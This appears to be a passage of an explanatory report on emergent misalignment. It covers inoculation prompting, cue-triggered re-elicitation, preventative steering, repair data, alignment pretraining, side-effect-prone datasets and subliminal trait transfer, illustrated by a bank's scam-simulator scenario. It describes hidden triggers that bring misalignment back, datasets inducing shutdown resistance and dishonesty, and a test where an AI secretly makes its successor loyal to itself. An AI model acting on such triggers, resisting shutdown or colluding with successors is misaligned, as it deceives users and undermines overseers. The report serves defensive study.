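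Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts bring misalignment back. They trained two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. In the smaller model, the average misalignment rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% when they restored the instruction. They then measured how similar the model's activations under each of many other prompts were to its average activations in the inoculated training examples. Li and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison in models before any bad training, whereas this one used the inoculated model.

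This similarity in activations predicted the misalignment rate better than a standard measure of similarity in meaning did. In the smaller model, its rank correlation with the rate was 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity in meaning. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. The gap was wider when the researchers inoculated against capital letters instead. Similarity in activations still had correlations of about 0.9, but similarity in meaning had a weak negative correlation.

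The measure could help a bank rank its draft prompts by risk if the bank had the model's parameters and the training examples. The result is a correlation, so it does not show that the similar activations cause the behaviour. It also comes from one family of models.

Behaviour tied to an unusual cue can also leak into conversations where the cue is absent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested this with an invented token, a unit of text that no customer would type, in a training stage between pre-training and post-training. All three prompts chosen as cues raised misalignment, although none contained the token, and replacing the token with English synonyms often brought out the behaviour. The strength of the leak varied widely between training runs.

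Inoculation instructions that work better may also be stronger triggers for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues describe a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani on risky financial advice, in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment also brought it back most strongly.

### Ways to reduce the leak

Leakage is usually smaller when the model learns from its own replies. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, milder variants of the instruction produced no misaligned replies. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reduce leakage.

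Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the restored instruction was 18.4% after training on another model's answers, and 3.1% when the examples included reasoning about why a wrong answer was wanted. The rate was 6.3% for the same examples with the reasoning removed, so the reasoning accounted for only part of the improvement.

These findings suggest that a developer should have the model write its own scam conversations under an explicit instruction, instead of training it on transcripts of human scammers. The model's conversations would probably be less realistic, though, and realism is the reason for building a simulator.

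*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a way to stop the cue from working after inoculation. The researchers record the model's replies without the inoculation prompt, then restore the prompt and train the model to give those same replies. A company could do this only for cues it knew about, so any others would remain. The method would also be of little use in a model that had to serve as the scam simulator too, because the simulator needs its prompt to work.

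### Preventative steering

Preventative steering works like inoculation prompting, but it acts on the model's activations instead of its prompt. It builds on the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. During fine-tuning, the developer steers the model toward an unwanted trait, such as flattery. The steering already makes flattering replies more likely, so training puts less pressure on the parameters to change in that direction. The developer stops steering after training, and ideally the model has learned the rest of the role without the flattery.

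Steering changes a model's activations directly, so it avoids the problem that a model can refuse an inoculation prompt telling it to deceive someone. But the steering vector still has to match the tactic. A vector for evil might reduce general malice without reducing false urgency, much as the general inoculation prompt left the insecure code in place.

Evidence on how well preventative steering works is limited. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences, including preventative steering with an "evil" vector. Dubiński and colleagues report that the most effective was mixing in ordinary examples that an aligned model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not. But mixing can leave a behaviour tied to a cue, so the ranking might change in a test that includes such cues. Dubiński and colleagues did not run such a test on steering because developers seldom use steering in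 production training.

A tactic learned for one role may carry over into others. Kwon and colleagues found that a trait returned when a prompt put the model in a state like the one it was in during training. A model whose activations were constantly pushed toward flattery during training might therefore flatter again when a prompt, such as an instruction to make customers feel special, pushed them the same way.

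### Repair with about 120 good examples

A developer can also try to repair a model that has already become misaligned. Wang and colleagues did further training on secure code with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

The repair took little data. The highest reported figure is 200 examples, a thirtieth of the number of bad examples that had caused the problem. That figure comes from the paper's summary table. Elsewhere the paper gives 120 examples but reports 35 training steps, which would make 140 at four examples per step. OpenAI's web page also gives four examples per step, but reports 30 steps, which does make 120.

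Repairing the model with correct health advice worked almost as well as repairing it with secure code, leaving 0.5% misalignment after 35 steps. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. A bank that repaired a scam-trained model with sound medical advice might therefore get a chatbot that seemed decent in general but still used false deadlines. Honest conversations about loans would be better repair data.

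Such a repair may hide a behaviour rather than remove it. Dubiński and colleagues gave similarly misaligned GPT-4o models up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions and did about as well as the original model on a test of common misconceptions. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

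Some of the behaviour remained, but the 0.41% rate is small compared with the rates of over 20% in models trained on mixtures. The remaining bad answers came from only two of the eight questions. The repair removed most of the measurable behaviour and hid a little of it. For other behaviours the hidden part could be larger, as with the agentic misalignment that survived Anthropic's safety training.

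Work on activations suggests why a few examples can have such a large effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that training on bad data weakens some internal features as well as strengthening the misaligned ones. Restoring certain weakened features made the models better behaved, but weakening the same features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Repair may therefore work partly by strengthening the helpful assistant features again, without erasing what the model learned from the bad data, in which case a cue could still trigger the bad behavior.

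### Favourable text about AI

Good examples don't have to show the model giving advice. The informal report *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* found that fine-tuning misaligned models on optimistic opinions about the future of AI returned them to their original levels of alignment. It also found that a model could learn a trigger from less data than earlier work had needed.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether favourable text about AI could protect a model in advance. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems behaving well under temptation. Each test described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one situation, an AI system could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

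The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on favourable text. The texts covered situations similar to those in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from sources the texts had not covered. Removing most discussion of AI from the data helped less, with the model still choosing the misaligned action 31% of the time. After the same post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model's rate was 34% and the other model's was 9%.

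Tice and colleagues also tested whether the favourable text reduced emergent misalignment after bad fine-tuning, and they found no benefit. The character mixture described earlier offers one possible reason. In that invented example, the con artist's weight rose from 1% to 91% after three scam messages. If favourable pre-training had cut his starting weight to 0.1%, reaching 91% would have taken only one more message.

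The models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from talking with a customer. Still, a bank should not assume that a model that behaved well before fine-tuning on scam data will still do so afterward.

### Predicting side effects from the data

Spotting a harmful dataset before training on it would take less work than fixing the model afterwards. Scam transcripts are obviously suspect, but a company might train a sales assistant on material that looks harmless. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite such a case in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. A dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and the finding led to changes in the training of its successor.

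Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues built a system to find more. Each dataset must make a model show some behaviour more often, look like ordinary training data, and surprise a reader who learns of its effect. In one method, a language model writes a description of a possible dataset, and another generates about 150 prompts and replies from it. The system trains a small model on these and scores the result. It then keeps the best descriptions, makes small changes to them and repeats the process.

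They measured surprise by asking a strong language model to list four likely side effects of a dataset:

surprise = 1 − (score of the closest guess)

The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Many of the datasets also affected larger models and models from other developers.

The researchers then tested people on 64 datasets that varied in how surprising they were. Machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time when predicting a behaviour that a dataset would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, but bigger models were not reliably better.

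The chance of catching a bad dataset in practice could be higher or lower than these figures. It could be higher because the system searched for data whose effects are hard to foresee, and ordinary datasets may be easier to judge. It could be lower because the task gave readers a behaviour to consider, while a bank would have to think of the possible side effects itself. A language model is probably worth using as a first reader, but a trial run on a small model would be a useful check. Removing suspicious examples afterwards might not fix the dataset, since the filters in the approval experiments led to subtler steering.

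### Traits that pass through clean data

Some datasets can pass on a trait that readers can't find in the text. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes data that doesn't mention it, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. Ye and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which student models acquired a preference for an animal, and even misalignment, from lists of numbers.

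In one later method, researchers instruct a teacher model to hold a certain attitude and have it write short replies to general prompts. They then use a keyword filter and an LLM judge to remove every reply that mentions or hints at the attitude. A model trained on the remaining replies can still pick up the attitude.

Another method measures how much more likely the teacher is to write each reply in an existing dataset when given an instruction describing the trait, then uses that difference to select examples. Each selected reply may be only slightly more typical of a model with the trait, but these small differences add up over thousands of replies. Zhao, Hu and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to flag risky role-play replies.

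This matters to the bank because developers often train one model on another's output. If the scam simulator wrote harmless practice questions for the help desk, the help desk's model might pick up some of the simulator's traits. It is unclear how likely a manipulative tactic is to spread this way. Ye and colleagues found that subliminal methods worked better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviours, and exploiting a lonely customer is closer to an open-ended behaviour.

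Tan and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation prompting can also block subliminal learning, but the developer would need to know which trait to name in the prompt. A simpler precaution is to have a model that was never trained on scams write the help desk's training data.
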